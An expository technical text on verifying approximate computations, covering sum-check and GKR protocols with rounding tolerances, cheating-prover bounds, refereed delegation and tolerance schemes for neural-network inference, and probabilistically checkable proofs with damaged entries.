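The prover claims that a polynomial g in v variables, of degree at most d in each, adds up to roughly H over all 2^v ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. The numbers are real or complex, and both parties may round.

In the first round, the prover sends H and a polynomial p1(x). This should be close to the sum of g over every variable except the first, with x in the first variable's place. The verifier checks that p1(0) + p1(1) is within δ of H, and replies with a random number r1 from a set S. In round k, the first k − 1 variables already have the values r1 to r(k−1), and the prover sends a polynomial pk(x) for the next variable. The verifier checks that

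|p(k−1)(r(k−1)) − (pk(0) + pk(1))| ≤ δ/2^(k−1).

After the last round, it computes g(r1, …, rv) itself and accepts if pv(rv) is within δ/2^v of the result.

The tolerance halves each round because a cheating prover can halve its error without any luck. If its claim is off by E, it can make pk(0) and pk(1) each off by E/2, then do the same in the next round. An honest prover can stay within the shrinking tolerance because it adds up half as many terms each round as in the one before, so less rounding error builds up.

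If each arithmetic operation is off by at most ε, a tolerance δ on the order of d·2^v·ε ensures that the honest prover always passes. To allow for its own rounding, the verifier accepts only if the difference it computes plus its largest possible rounding error is at most δ. Any number format that meets these error bounds works.

Suppose g is x1 + x2, whose true total is 4, and δ is 0.01. The honest prover should send 1 + 2x but sends 1.001 + 2.002x. The values at 0 and 1 add up to 4.004, which is within δ of 4, so the check passes. If the verifier draws 0.5, the polynomial gives 2.002. The prover's next message, 0.5 + x, is correct. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 2, which differs from 2.002 by less than the new tolerance of 0.005. The error in the slope stays small here because the random numbers lie between 0 and 1.

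### How a cheating prover shrinks its error

The error polynomial is the difference between the polynomial the prover sends and the one it should have sent. In exact sum-check, this polynomial has so few zeros that choosing a random point almost always leaves the prover with a false claim. A slightly false claim is no easier to defend than a very false one. When the verifier allows a tolerance, however, any reduction in the error helps a cheating prover.

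For example, let g be x1 + x2 + … + x10, whose true total is 5,120, and let δ be 0.001. A cheating prover claims 5,121. The honest first message is 2,304 + 512x, but the prover sends 2,304 + 513x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5,121. The error polynomial is x, so after the verifier draws r1 between 0 and 1, the remaining claim is off by only r1. In the next round the prover uses the error polynomial r1·x, and it continues the same way in later rounds.

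After ten rounds, the claim is off by the product of all ten random numbers. The verifier accepts if this error is at most 0.001/1,024, or about one in a million, so it accepts about 12% of the time. A cheat that splits its error evenly in nine rounds and relies on a lucky draw in the other succeeds only about once in 1,000 attempts. Shrinking the error gradually works better because moderately lucky draws are common and their effects multiply.

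Bitan and colleagues generalize this attack in an appendix. The cheating prover starts with an error of Δ and aims to reduce it to δ/2^v over v rounds, dividing it by 2(Δ/δ)^(1/v) in each. For each round, it chooses an error polynomial that achieves this reduction at as many of the verifier's possible draws as it can.

### Bounding where a polynomial is small

To limit the attack, the proof needs to know how often a polynomial can be small if it is large somewhere. The Soviet mathematician Evgeny Remez answered this for an interval in 1936. Tikhonov and Yuditskii (2018), in *Sharp Remez inequality*, found the exact answer for the unit circle, the set of complex numbers at distance 1 from zero. If a polynomial of degree d is no larger than c on a fraction μ of the circle, then nowhere on the circle is it larger than

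c · Td(1/sin(πμ/2)).

Here Td is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree d, so T1(y) = y and T2(y) = 2y² − 1. For an interval, the expression in brackets becomes 2/μ − 1.

Under these formulas, a polynomial of degree 2 can stay below 1% of its peak on at most 9% of the circle, or 25% of an interval. It can stay below a millionth of its peak on at most 0.09% of the circle, or 0.28% of an interval. These limits rise with the degree, which helps a cheat. At degree 4, the polynomial can stay below 1% of its peak on a third of the circle. Tikhonov and Yuditskii also identified the polynomials that reach the limit, and the cheat in the appendix uses them.

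The verifier draws from a finite set S of evenly spaced points on the circle. The polynomial is small on at most d arcs, and an arc covering a fraction λ of the circle contains at most λ|S| + 1 of these points. The probability of drawing a point where the polynomial is small is therefore at most d/|S| + μ. When the tolerance is zero, μ is zero and this becomes d/|S|, the classical bound for one round.

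Since a prover has less room to cheat when the random numbers come from the circle, it makes sense to draw complex ones even when the data are real. The verifier still compares values at 0 and 1. The point 1 is on the circle and 0 is inside it. A polynomial's size inside the circle can't exceed its maximum on the circle, so an error at either point implies an error at least as large somewhere on the circle.

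No similarly useful inequality exists for polynomials in many variables. In the ten-variable example, the final error x1·x2·…·x10 is 1 when all the variables are 1, but below 0.001 at more than 80% of the points where each variable is between 0 and 1. The proof therefore has to follow the error through the rounds.

### The bound and a worked example

Suppose the prover's claim is off by E at the start of round k. To pass the check, the sum pk(0) + pk(1) must be off by at least E − δ/2^(k−1), so the error polynomial must reach at least half that size somewhere. The random draw then shrinks the error by some factor, and a Remez-type inequality limits how often the factor can be large. Over v rounds, the halving of the error cancels against the halving of the tolerance, and the slack in all the checks together is worth at most (v + 1)δ to the cheat. To succeed from an initial error of Δ, it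 therefore needs shrink factors whose product is at least Δ/((v + 1)δ). Bitan and colleagues derive the bound

soundness error ≤ vd/|S| + 2^v · ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c).

The constant c is about 2d on the circle and 3d on an interval, where d is the degree. For d = 2, the values are 3.97 and 5.86.

For v = 10 and d = 2 on the circle, with S large enough to make the first term negligible, a soundness error of one half requires (11δ/Δ)^(1/3.97) to be 2^−11. Δ/δ is then about 2^47, so 47 bits of precision separate the tolerance from the error that the verifier can catch. On an interval, the gap would be 68 bits. If S has only 80 points, the first term is 1/4, and the gap on the circle grows to 51 bits. The formula is somewhat pessimistic because its exponent was chosen for a clean result. Optimising the exponent numerically reduces the 47 bits to 41.

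A gap of 47 bits means that the honest prover's answer must be about 14 decimal digits more accurate than the error the verifier can rule out. If the verifier wants to catch errors of 1, δ is about 7 × 10^−15 and the tolerance in the final check is about 7 × 10^−18. Standard double-precision numbers just above 1 are 2.2 × 10^−16 apart, so for values of that size the parties need a more precise format, which they can get by combining several machine words for each number.

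The verifier doesn't have to choose Δ in advance, since only δ appears in its checks. For a given δ, the bound on the chance of accepting a false claim halves whenever the error in the claim grows about 16-fold. Achieving a soundness error of 2^−40 in a single run requires a gap of 202 bits. Alternatively, the verifier can run the protocol 40 times with a gap of 47 bits and accept only if every run passes. This doesn't reduce completeness because the honest prover always passes.

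A simpler proof would treat each round separately, as the classical one does. In the example, it would use a factor chosen so that the error shrinks by that factor or more with probability at most 1/20 in any one round, and so with probability at most one half in any of the ten rounds. On the circle this factor is 324. The proof must then allow for the error shrinking by nearly this much in every round, which adds up to 83 bits. But such large reductions are rare, and at half or more of the points the error shrinks by no more than a factor of 3. The 47-bit bound accounts for how likely each reduction is. Its advantage grows with the number of variables, because the gap in the simpler proof grows like vd·log v instead of vd.

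Bitan and colleagues apply the protocol to a researcher who has two long lists of numbers, one stored at each of two hospitals, and wants to convince a verifier that they are uncorrelated by showing that the products of matching entries add up to roughly zero. Even if both hospitals are honest, they can't compute this sum without exchanging about as many bits as there are entries. With the researcher as prover, 30 rounds are enough for lists of 2^30 entries (about a billion), and each hospital only has to evaluate a polynomial for its own list at the verifier's random point. Numerical optimisation gives a gap of 111 bits for a soundness error of one half, and 227 bits for an error of 2^−30 with a larger set S.

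In other settings, small errors allowed in each check can grow into a large error in the result. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) considers a verifier that checks a neural network one layer at a time, allowing an error of δ in each. Anyone who builds the network can add channels that carry only zeros in an honest run and double their contents at every layer. With 20 layers and δ = 0.001, a cheating prover can put 0.001 into such a channel at the first layer. Eighteen doublings raise it to 262, and an output weight of about 0.15 turns that into a shift of 40, which is enough to move the output from any value between −20 and 20 to any other. When run honestly, the altered network computes exactly the same function as the original, so testing its outputs would not reveal the added channels. This doesn't contradict the sum-check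 result, whose proof limits how much the errors from one check can affect the next.

### Removing the interaction

In sum-check, the verifier sends only random numbers. With the Fiat–Shamir method, the prover generates these itself by applying to the conversation so far a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. The prover can then publish the whole proof for anyone to check. But a cheating prover can retry in private, changing its message slightly and hashing again whenever the hash gives an unhelpful number.

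Without interaction, soundness depends on the round-by-round error, which is the highest probability that a single random draw gives a cheating prover a way to succeed when it previously had none. A cheating prover that can compute Q hashes succeeds with probability at most about Q times this error. In exact sum-check, the round-by-round error is d/|S|, only v times smaller than the bound for the whole protocol, so removing the interaction weakens soundness only slightly.

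In the approximate protocol it does much more. On the circle, the round-by-round error is at most

d/|S| + 2(δ/Δ)^(1/(vd)).

The gradual attack shows that this bound is tight up to small constant factors. In the example with ten variables and a gap of 47 bits, the cheat has to divide its error by 52 in every round. A suitable polynomial of degree 2 does this on about 14% of the circle, so the cheat needs about seven tries per round and about 70 in all. Making the whole reduction in a single round would take about 17 million tries.

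For 128 bits of security, meaning that a forger needs about 2^128 hashes, the example requires a gap of about 2,580 bits. In general, λ bits of security require a gap of about vd(λ + 1) bits. This largely cancels the advantage over running sum-check with exact real or complex numbers, which also needs precision that grows in proportion to vdλ.

In earlier protocols with r rounds and soundness error s, the round-by-round error is roughly either s or s^(1/r). In approximate sum-check, it is about s^(2/r) on the circle and s^(3/r) on an interval. Bitan and colleagues know of no other natural protocol that behaves this way. They conjecture that running kr copies in parallel would raise the round-by-round error to the power k without requiring more precision in each copy. Researchers have proved this only for protocols whose round-by-round error is about s^(1/r).

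### Proving a rounded computation exactly

The older approach keeps sum-check exact and changes the computation. To encode a real number, a system multiplies it by a power of two, rounds the result to a whole number, and stores the remainder modulo a prime. *Bionetta* (2025), which describes a proof system for machine learning, gives the example of multiplying 0.2 by −0.3 with five binary places and the prime 9,967. The two numbers become 6 and −10, and the system stores −10 as 9,957. The product, −60, has ten binary places, so it stands for −60/1,024, or about −0.0586 instead of the exact −0.06.

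Multiplying two numbers adds their binary places, so the numbers soon become unmanageable unless the system rounds them. If a matrix's entries start with 16 binary places, they need 65,536 binary places after the matrix is squared 12 times. Sum-check handles additions and multiplications directly, but not rounding.

Chen, Cheon and colleagues, in *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation*, solve this by writing rounding as a polynomial. They work modulo p^e for a prime p, so each number has e digits in base p. A polynomial of fairly low degree sets the last digit to zero. With two digits in base 3, for example, the polynomial is −x(x − 1)(x − 2) modulo 9. At x = 5 (12 in base 3), it gives −60, which is 3 modulo 9 (10 in base 3). Dividing by 3 removes the zero. The prover then proves the whole computation exactly, including each rounding step.

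In experiments on a laptop, proving one multiplication of 128 × 128 matrices at a depth of 12 squarings took three minutes. The same proof without rounding would take an estimated two and a half hours. At a depth of six, rounding could add more time than it saved.

This approach needs no gap between acceptance and rejection thresholds, since the verifier accepts exactly one output. But as Das and colleagues point out, the proof gives no direct guarantee about the exact result. A separate analysis has to bound how far the rounded output can be from it.

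It is harder to say which approach takes less computation. With v = 10, d = 2 and a soundness error of 2^−40, exact arithmetic on real numbers needs roughly 800 bits of precision, because each round adds about 80. Approximate sum-check needs a gap of about 200 bits. Other recent methods translate exact claims about whole numbers or fractions into arithmetic modulo a large random prime. Bitan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not always need less precision than these. They expect to save time because their prover does fewer high-precision operations and can use a processor's built-in floating-point instructions, but they have not yet measured a working implementation.

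An approximate guarantee suits the hospital example, where the output is a number and a small error does little harm. Language models are different because they choose each token (a word or part of one) by comparing scores. *Sable* (2026), which presents a system for proving that a server ran a language model exactly as specified, points out that one changed choice alters every later token, so a tiny numerical difference can produce a different text. It therefore fixes the arithmetic to the last bit. To prove this exact computation for a single sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, the prover has to commit to about 600 billion field elements and perform about 700 billion table lookups.

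## Delegating a whole circuit when both sides round

Sum-check verifies one large sum, but most computations have many steps that feed into one another. In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum published GKR, a protocol for arithmetic circuits, which break a computation into gates that each add or multiply two numbers. GKR runs sum-check once for each layer of gates. Bitan and colleagues left an approximate version of GKR as an open problem, and Das and colleagues supplied one in November 2026.

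### From the output back to the inputs

The circuit's gates are arranged in layers. Layer 0 holds the output, the last layer holds the inputs, and each gate outside the last layer takes its two numbers from the next layer. The verifier has the inputs and the wiring (which gates feed which). To avoid computing all the gates in between, it reduces the prover's claim about the output to a claim about layer 1, then to one about layer 2, and so on. The last claim is about the inputs, and the verifier can check it directly.

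To use sum-check, the protocol turns the values in each layer into a polynomial. Suppose the output gate multiplies two gates in layer 1 whose values are 5 and 3. If their labels are 0 and 1, the polynomial V(z) = 5 − 2z gives each gate's value at its label. A second polynomial, (1 − u)v, describes the wiring. It is 1 when u = 0 and v = 1, and 0 for the other pairs of labels. The output is the sum of (1 − u)v·V(u)·V(v) over all pairs of labels, and the only nonzero term is 5 × 3.

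Sum-check reduces the claim about this sum to a claim about the same expression at a random point, say u = 2 and v = 4. The verifier can compute the wiring factor itself, but it needs V(2) and V(4) from the prover. One claim about the output has become two claims about layer 1. If the number of claims doubled in every layer, there would be over a thousand after ten layers.

GKR merges the two claims by drawing a line through the two points. On the line 2 + 2t, the polynomial V becomes 1 − 4t, and the prover sends this to the verifier. The verifier checks that the values at t = 0 and t = 1 match the claims V(2) = 1 and V(4) = −3. It then draws a random t, say 3, and carries on with the single claim that V(8) = −11. (The real protocol does all this in modular arithmetic, and its labels usually have several coordinates.)

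For a circuit with S gates, L layers and n inputs, the honest prover's running time is polynomial in S, and the verifier's is n times a polynomial in L and log S. A wide, shallow circuit therefore takes much less time to check than to run. These bounds hold for circuits whose wiring is regular enough for a program with very little memory to generate. For an irregular circuit, the verifier would have to go through all the gates to evaluate the wiring polynomials, though it can do this in advance if it knows the circuit before the input arrives.

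### Three difficulties with rounding

Das and colleagues identify three places where rounding causes trouble, one of which is multiplication. The verifier multiplies claimed values whenever it checks a layer, so the effect of an error in one value on the product grows with the size of the other. If two claimed values near 1,000 are each too high by 0.001, their product is too high by about 2.

Merging two claims along a line causes a different problem, because the bounds on how often a polynomial can be small apply to the unit circle, and the line usually leaves it. For example, the line through 1 and −1 also passes through 3.

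Changes in the error can also compound from layer to layer. If each layer lets a cheating prover shrink its error a little, a badly wrong claim about the output could become a nearly correct claim about the inputs.

The protocol uses a public bound on the size of the gate values to limit how much multiplication can amplify rounding errors. The verifier rejects any claimed value larger than an honest prover could send. It also sets each layer's tolerance wide enough to allow the largest error that honest rounding can cause in the product.

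To stay on the circle, Das and colleagues label the gates with complex roots of unity, which are evenly spaced points on the unit circle, such as 1 and −1, or 1, i, −1 and −i. With the labels 1 and −1 for the gates in the example, V(z) becomes 4 + z. The verifier draws its random numbers from a finer set of N roots of unity.

The protocol replaces the line with a new way of merging claims. Suppose the prover claims that V(u) = a and V(v) = b. The verifier keeps the points u and v, draws another random root of unity, λ, and continues with the claim that V(u) + λV(v) = a + λb. This combination is still a weighted sum of the gate values in one layer, so the next sum-check can treat it as a single claim.

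A cheating prover wants the errors in a and b to cancel, but it has to send both values before it sees λ. Suppose a is 0.1 too high and b is 0.1 too low. The combined error is then 0.1(1 − λ), whose size is below 0.001 only if λ lies within about 0.6 degrees of 1. This happens about 0.3% of the time. In general, the probability that the combined error is at most β times the larger of the two errors is at most β + 1/N.

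Das and colleagues choose the thresholds backward from the input layer so that errors can't compound unnoticed. The verifier can compute the correct value of the last claim, so its final check catches every error above 5Δ0, where Δ0 is the acceptance threshold and also sets how much rounding the protocol allows in each step. They then calculate how large an error must be before the last merge to stay above 5Δ0 afterwards, except with a small probability. They do the same for the sum-check round before that, and continue up to the output. Δ0 must be small enough that the threshold at the output is at most Δ.

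The resulting theorem covers any rejection threshold Δ > 0 and any soundness error ε between 0 and 1. For each choice there is an acceptance threshold Δ0 below Δ that gives the protocol perfect completeness and a soundness error of at most ε. For circuits with regular wiring and a constant ε, the costs with b-bit numbers are:

- polynomial in S and b for the prover's time
- n + 1 times a polynomial in L, log S and b for the verifier's time
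- polynomial in L, log S and b for the communication.

Das and colleagues describe this as the first doubly efficient proof in which both parties compute approximately. They also give a faster prover for wiring polynomials of the lowest possible degree. Once this prover has accurate gate values, it computes all its messages in a number of operations proportional to S log S.

### Precision at depth 10 and depth 100

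How much more accurate than Δ must an honest prover be? For lowest-degree wiring polynomials and Δ ≤ 1, the bound is

log(Δ/Δ0) = O(L·log S·log(L·log S/ε) + L·log B),

where B is the public bound on the gate values. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of bits grows in proportion to the depth L.

Consider a circuit with 1,024 gates in each layer below the output, gate values of at most 1, labels built from 1 and −1, and a soundness error of one half. At depth 10, the protocol has 290 rounds of sum-check. The proof allows for the error to shrink by about 29 bits in each round and 37 bits at each merge, so the gap between Δ0 and Δ is about 8,700 bits, or 2,600 decimal digits. At depth 100, the gap is about 110,000 bits, or 33,000 digits. It grows nearly 13 times for a tenfold increase in depth because, with more rounds, the proof must also allow for unluckier draws in each round.

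The protocol is not worth using for circuits of this size. The prover's messages would take up about 2 megabytes at depth 10 and 250 megabytes at depth 100, but the circuits have only about 10,000 and 100,000 gates, so the verifier would do better to run them itself. The protocol is more useful for much wider circuits, because the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the width.

The bound gives a sufficient precision, but a smaller one may also work. Like the simpler proof for sum-check, the proof for circuits allows for a large reduction in every round. For a single sum-check with 290 rounds and the same degree, the sharper bound of Bitan and colleagues is about 1,160 bits. A similar analysis for circuits might lower the 8,700-bit bound considerably.

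Exact arithmetic scales far worse, because the number of binary places can double in every layer, as it does when a matrix is squared repeatedly. Inputs with 16 places could produce an output with about 2 × 10^31 places at depth 100. The approximate protocol makes this growth roughly linear instead of exponential if the gate values stay moderate. They don't in a circuit that starts with 2 and squares it in every layer, where the values reach 2^1,024 at depth 10 and log B doubles with each further layer.

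### An unavoidable cost in a circuit with three gates

A wiring polynomial only has to be correct at the gate labels. Many polynomials have the same values there, and designers may choose one of higher degree because the verifier can evaluate it quickly. Das and colleagues prove that this choice can magnify honest errors without limit.

Their example has two input gates, labelled 1 and −1, and an output gate that adds the first input to itself. The simplest wiring polynomial is (1 + u)(1 + v)/4. Adding G(u² − 1) doesn't change its values at the labels, where u² is 1, so the new polynomial describes the same circuit for any number G.

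Suppose both inputs are 0.5 and the prover's copies of them are 0.001 too high. No coefficient in the prover's first message changes by more than 0.001 when G = 0, but some change by about 4,000 when G = 1,000,000. The number of gates, the degree and the size of the gate values are the same for every G above zero, so these three quantities are not enough to determine how accurate the prover's gate values must be.

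The missing information is the size of the wiring polynomial's coefficients. If their absolute values add up to at most W, the error in the prover's messages grows at most in proportion to W, so about log W extra bits of accuracy compensate for it. That is 21 bits for G = 1,000,000. For lowest-degree wiring polynomials, W is at most S and few extra bits are needed.

### Two providers and a referee

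Neural networks usually run on 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, far below the precision these proofs require. Giving the same job to two providers and comparing their results takes less computation. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed this method, called refereed delegation. If the providers disagree, a referee with little computing power finds the first step where their computations differ and recomputes only that step. The providers act much like the two sides in a debate. The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest, but has no protection if both return the same wrong answer.

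*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to training and running neural networks. During training, each provider saves snapshots of the model and sends the referee a hash, or short fingerprint, of each. The referee looks for the first snapshot on which the providers differ. They then rerun the stretch of training just before it with more frequent snapshots, and the process repeats until only one training step is left. The referee compares hashes within that step to find the first operator, such as a matrix multiplication, on which the providers disagree. It recomputes only this operator, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. With 20 snapshots at each level, the providers rerun less than 6% of the training.

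Numbers that differ even slightly have different hashes. Two honest providers can therefore end up in a dispute because their hardware adds numbers in different orders, and the referee may rule against one of them. Such differences are common. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of a Qwen 3 language model on the same input produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always picked the most likely next token. *Game of Coding* (2026) concludes that dispute-based verification is ineffective for approximate computing. To avoid the problem, a protocol can either make honest runs identical or tolerate the differences between them.

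### Making honest runs identical

RepOps, a software library by Arun and colleagues, makes every GPU perform floating-point operations in the same order, which leaves some of the hardware idle. On an A100 GPU, RepOps increased the running time of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 58% for inference and 67% for training. On a T4, which has less memory, the increases were 218% and 374%. For an 8-billion-parameter model on a larger A100, inference took 98% longer. The client also has to pay for two providers. Even so, the total overhead is far below that of a cryptographic proof, which Arun and colleagues put at 10,000 times the original computation or more. RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU.

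Most of this overhead may be avoidable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary inference software gives bit-identical results when conditions such as the GPU model, software versions, number format and batch size (how many requests the GPU processes together) are the same. Only the batch size changes from one pass through the model to the next, so the provider needs to record just one extra integer per pass. Some routines for compressed models were exceptions, because their parallel threads add results in whatever order they finish.

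A referee doesn't need the same GPU as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces every rounding step of four NVIDIA GPU models, and used it to predict a complete pass through a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Requiring an exact match also leaves a cheating provider no tolerance to exploit. But the referee must know how each GPU and software library orders its additions, and this may be hard to keep up with as both change.

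### Tolerating honest differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) lets providers use their normal software and accepts small differences. One provider runs the model, and its result stands unless someone reruns the computation and objects within a set period. The parties to a dispute then narrow it to a single operator, much as in *Verde*, except that they look for the first difference above a tolerance.

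One way to set this tolerance is to derive a limit from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. In the worst case, the rounding error of a sum grows in proportion to the number of additions. If the errors behave randomly, it grows roughly with the square root of that number. For 4,096 additions in 32-bit arithmetic, the worst-case limit is 0.024% of the sum of the numbers' absolute values. The limit for random errors is 0.0015%, and it holds with a probability of at least 99.93%.

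The alternative is to measure how much honest runs differ. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU. For each operator and each pair of GPUs, they recorded the spread of differences from the 1st percentile to the maximum. They set the limit at each percentile to three times the largest value found there. Because the limits apply at every percentile, a cheating provider can't push all of an operator's outputs to the maximum difference. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

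In a dispute over a single operator, a result outside the theoretical limit can settle the matter. If the result is within the limit, a committee recomputes the operator and votes on whether the result meets the measured tolerance, so the protocol relies on an honest majority in the committee.

The required software settings slowed a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters by 0.3%. For the models tested, the challenger in a dispute did between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as one run of the model. No honest run triggered a dispute in tests on 1,000 inputs, but if the true false-alarm rate were 0.3%, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no false alarms in 1,000 runs. At that rate, a service that checked a million requests a day would face 3,000 false disputes daily. Results from a type of GPU missing from the calibration might also exceed the tolerances.

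Yao and colleagues searched for small errors that a cheating provider could use to change a model's prediction without exceeding the tolerance. None of their attacks succeeded against the measured tolerances. Against the theoretical limits alone, attacks on the Qwen model succeeded up to 2.4% of the time under the square-root version and up to 12.6% under the worst-case version. A tolerance that never rejects honest rounding can therefore be too loose to stop a cheat. The failed attacks do not prove that the measured tolerances are safe, since a better search might succeed. Yao and colleagues also attacked ordinary networks, not ones like Zamir's, which are designed to double a small error at every layer.

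Karvonen and colleagues compare only the tokens a language model produces. A model normally picks tokens partly at random, but if the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, over 98% of their tokens match. Where they differ, the verifier measures how close its own model came to picking the provider's token. It raises an alarm if the average difference over many tokens exceeds a threshold based on honest runs. After 300 tokens, the test separated honest providers almost perfectly from ones that had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits.

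The threshold has to allow for honest runs on every type of GPU the verifier accepts, so small changes can go undetected. With one Qwen model, A100 and H200 GPUs differed enough to make it hard to detect a 10% increase in temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen. Detection was much better when the provider and the verifier both used H200s.

False alarms also weaken the financial penalties that many of these systems use to deter cheating. According to Yao and colleagues, the penalty must exceed the money saved by cheating divided by the difference between the chance of catching a cheat and the false-alarm rate. Suppose cheating saves $1 per job and the chance of being caught is 5%. Without false alarms, any penalty above $20 is enough. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the penalty must be above $25, and an honest provider loses at least 25 cents per job on average. If the false-alarm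 rate reached 5%, no penalty would deter cheating, because honest and dishonest providers would pay it equally often. *OPFL* (2026), a scheme for checking participants who jointly train a model on their own data, allows a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting an honest participant.

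## Probabilistically checkable proofs that are damaged or imperfect

In a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, the prover writes down all its answers in advance, so it can't adapt them to the verifier's questions. Honest errors are wrong symbols in a fixed string, and a verifier that reads only a few symbols will usually miss them.

### Checking a proof by reading a few bits

The verifier is given the claim and can look up any position in a string that the prover supplies. It uses coin tosses to choose q positions, reads them, and accepts or rejects. If the claim is true, some string must make the verifier accept with probability at least c. If the claim is false, no string may make it accept with probability above s.

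The PCP theorem, which several groups of researchers proved in the early 1990s, guarantees a PCP of polynomial length for every claim in NP, the class of claims that have conventional proofs of polynomial length. The PCP has perfect completeness and a soundness error of 1/2, and the verifier reads only a constant number of its bits. In Harsha and Sudan's *Small PCPs with Low Query Complexity*, the verifier reads 16 bits and the soundness error is just above 1/2. The length of their proof grows slightly faster than the cube of the original proof's length.

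The prover encodes the proof so that a single mistake affects many of the possible checks. Without this encoding, a verifier that read only a few lines would probably miss a mistake confined to one line of a 1,000-line proof.

Suppose the prover claims to know k bits that satisfy 1,000 equations modulo 2, such as w1 + w4 + w7 = 1. If the bits violate only one equation, a verifier that checks one equation at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of detecting the violation. To make violations easier to detect, the prover writes down the Hadamard code of its bits, a table that gives the sum modulo 2 of every subset of the bits. The verifier tosses a coin for each equation to decide whether to include it, then adds up the included equations. The left-hand sides combine into the sum of a single subset, so the verifier can check the combined equation by reading one table entry. If the bits violate any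 equations, the verifier includes an odd number of the violated ones with probability exactly 1/2, and the combined equation then fails.

The prover might also write a table that doesn't encode any bits. The verifier checks for this with the linearity test, which compares three entries. It also uses self-correction to get the entry it needs from two entries at random positions, so it reads five bits in all.

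Anyone can solve linear equations without a prover, but quadratic equations, with terms such as w1w4, can express every claim in NP. For these, the prover adds a second table that encodes the products of all pairs of bits, and the verifier also checks that the two tables are consistent.

### What damage costs

Suppose a fraction η of the positions in a valid proof string are corrupted. If each of the verifier's q queries, taken by itself, is equally likely to land anywhere in the string, the verifier reads a corrupted position with probability at most qη. Otherwise it reads exactly what it would have read in the valid proof. Completeness therefore falls from c to at least c − qη. The soundness error stays the same because its bound already applies to every possible string.

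With 16 queries and η = 1%, the verifier accepts a true claim at least 84% of the time and a false one about half the time. By the formula for repeated runs, 120 runs, which read 1,920 bits in total, bring both error probabilities below 1 in 1,000. The runs are independent without any assumption about the prover, because the string is fixed and the verifier tosses fresh coins each time. But at η of about 3%, qη reaches 1/2 and the guarantee no longer holds.

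The condition on the queries matters because if the verifier reads the first position in every run, one wrong bit there can make every run fail. Self-correction helps avoid this problem. In the example with linear equations, each of the five positions the verifier reads is random, so the completeness is at least 1 − 5η.

### Accepting strings that are close to valid

A property tester reads a few positions of a string to check whether it has some property, such as being a valid encoding. Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld (2004), in *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation*, call a string ε-far from a property if at least a fraction ε of it must change for it to have the property. A standard tester must accept strings with the property and reject strings that are ε-far from it, but it may accept or reject a string that has one wrong bit.

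A tolerant tester must also accept strings that are close enough to having the property. Like the protocols for approximate computation, it has an acceptance threshold and a larger rejection threshold. A tester that works for every such pair can estimate how far a string is from having the property by trying one pair after another.

Some standard testers already tolerate some errors. In the linearity test, which compares three bits of a table at a time, a table within 1% of a valid encoding fails at most 3% of comparisons, and a table at least 10% away fails at least 10%. So a verifier that makes 2,820 comparisons and rejects if more than 6.5% fail will be wrong less than once in 1,000 times in either case. The same bounds can't separate tables that are 1% and 2% away, because the first may fail 3% of comparisons and the second only 2%.

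### Low-degree tests and proofs of proximity

The Hadamard code is far too long for most purposes, since encoding 1,000 bits takes 2^1,000 entries. Shorter PCPs use polynomials of low degree. Suppose the prover arranges about a million numbers in a grid of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, and works modulo the prime 8,191. Some polynomial in two variables, with degree at most 1,023 in each, takes these values on the grid. The prover writes down the polynomial's values at all 67 million points, in a table about 64 times as long as the original data. Two different such polynomials agree on at most a quarter of the points, so even a small change to the data changes most of the table.

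A low-degree test checks whether a table comes from such a polynomial. Like self-correction, it uses the fact that on any straight line the polynomial reduces to one in a single variable, here of degree at most 2,046. The verifier could read 2,048 points on a random line and check that they fit such a one-variable polynomial. But with that many queries, one wrong entry in every 4,096 would lower the guaranteed completeness to 1/2.

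The prover can fix this by adding a second table that gives the polynomial for each line. The verifier reads the entry for one line and checks that it matches the first table's value at one point on that line. If the field is large enough compared with the degree, and the first table is far from every low-degree polynomial, this check often fails. The verifier makes only two queries, so a fraction η of wrong entries in each table lowers completeness by at most 2η.

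But each entry in the table of lines is about 27,000 bits long. To avoid reading it all, the verifier can treat the comparison as a new claim and ask for a small PCP of that claim. This saves nothing if checking the small PCP means reading the whole entry, which is now the input. Ben-Sasson, Goldreich and colleagues (2005) therefore developed PCPs of proximity, whose verifier reads only a few positions of the input and of the proof. It accepts a valid input with a correct proof, and rejects, with a fixed probability, an input that is far from every valid one. It can't reliably reject an input with a single wrong bit because it will almost never read that bit.

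An added proof can make a property easy to test but leave it hard to test tolerantly. *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties* (Fischer and Fortnow, 2006) uses PCPs of proximity to construct a property that a standard tester can check with a constant number of queries, while any tolerant tester for it needs a number of queries that grows as a power of the string's length.

The construction requires each valid string to contain many copies of hard-to-test data, followed by a PCP of proximity. A standard tester relies on the proof, which takes up so little of the string that erasing it leaves the string close to valid. A tolerant tester must still accept the string after the proof is erased, so it has to test the data without the proof.

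### Håstad's three-bit test

In 1997, Johan Håstad proved that a verifier needs to read just three bits of a proof if it may occasionally reject an honest one. It checks only whether the three bits add up to a given value modulo 2. For any ε above zero, every claim in NP has such a PCP with completeness at least 1 − ε and soundness error at most 1/2 + ε.

*On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) states the result in terms of equations. Each possible check is an equation in three bits of the proof. It is NP-hard to tell whether some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the equations or no assignment satisfies more than 1/2 + ε.

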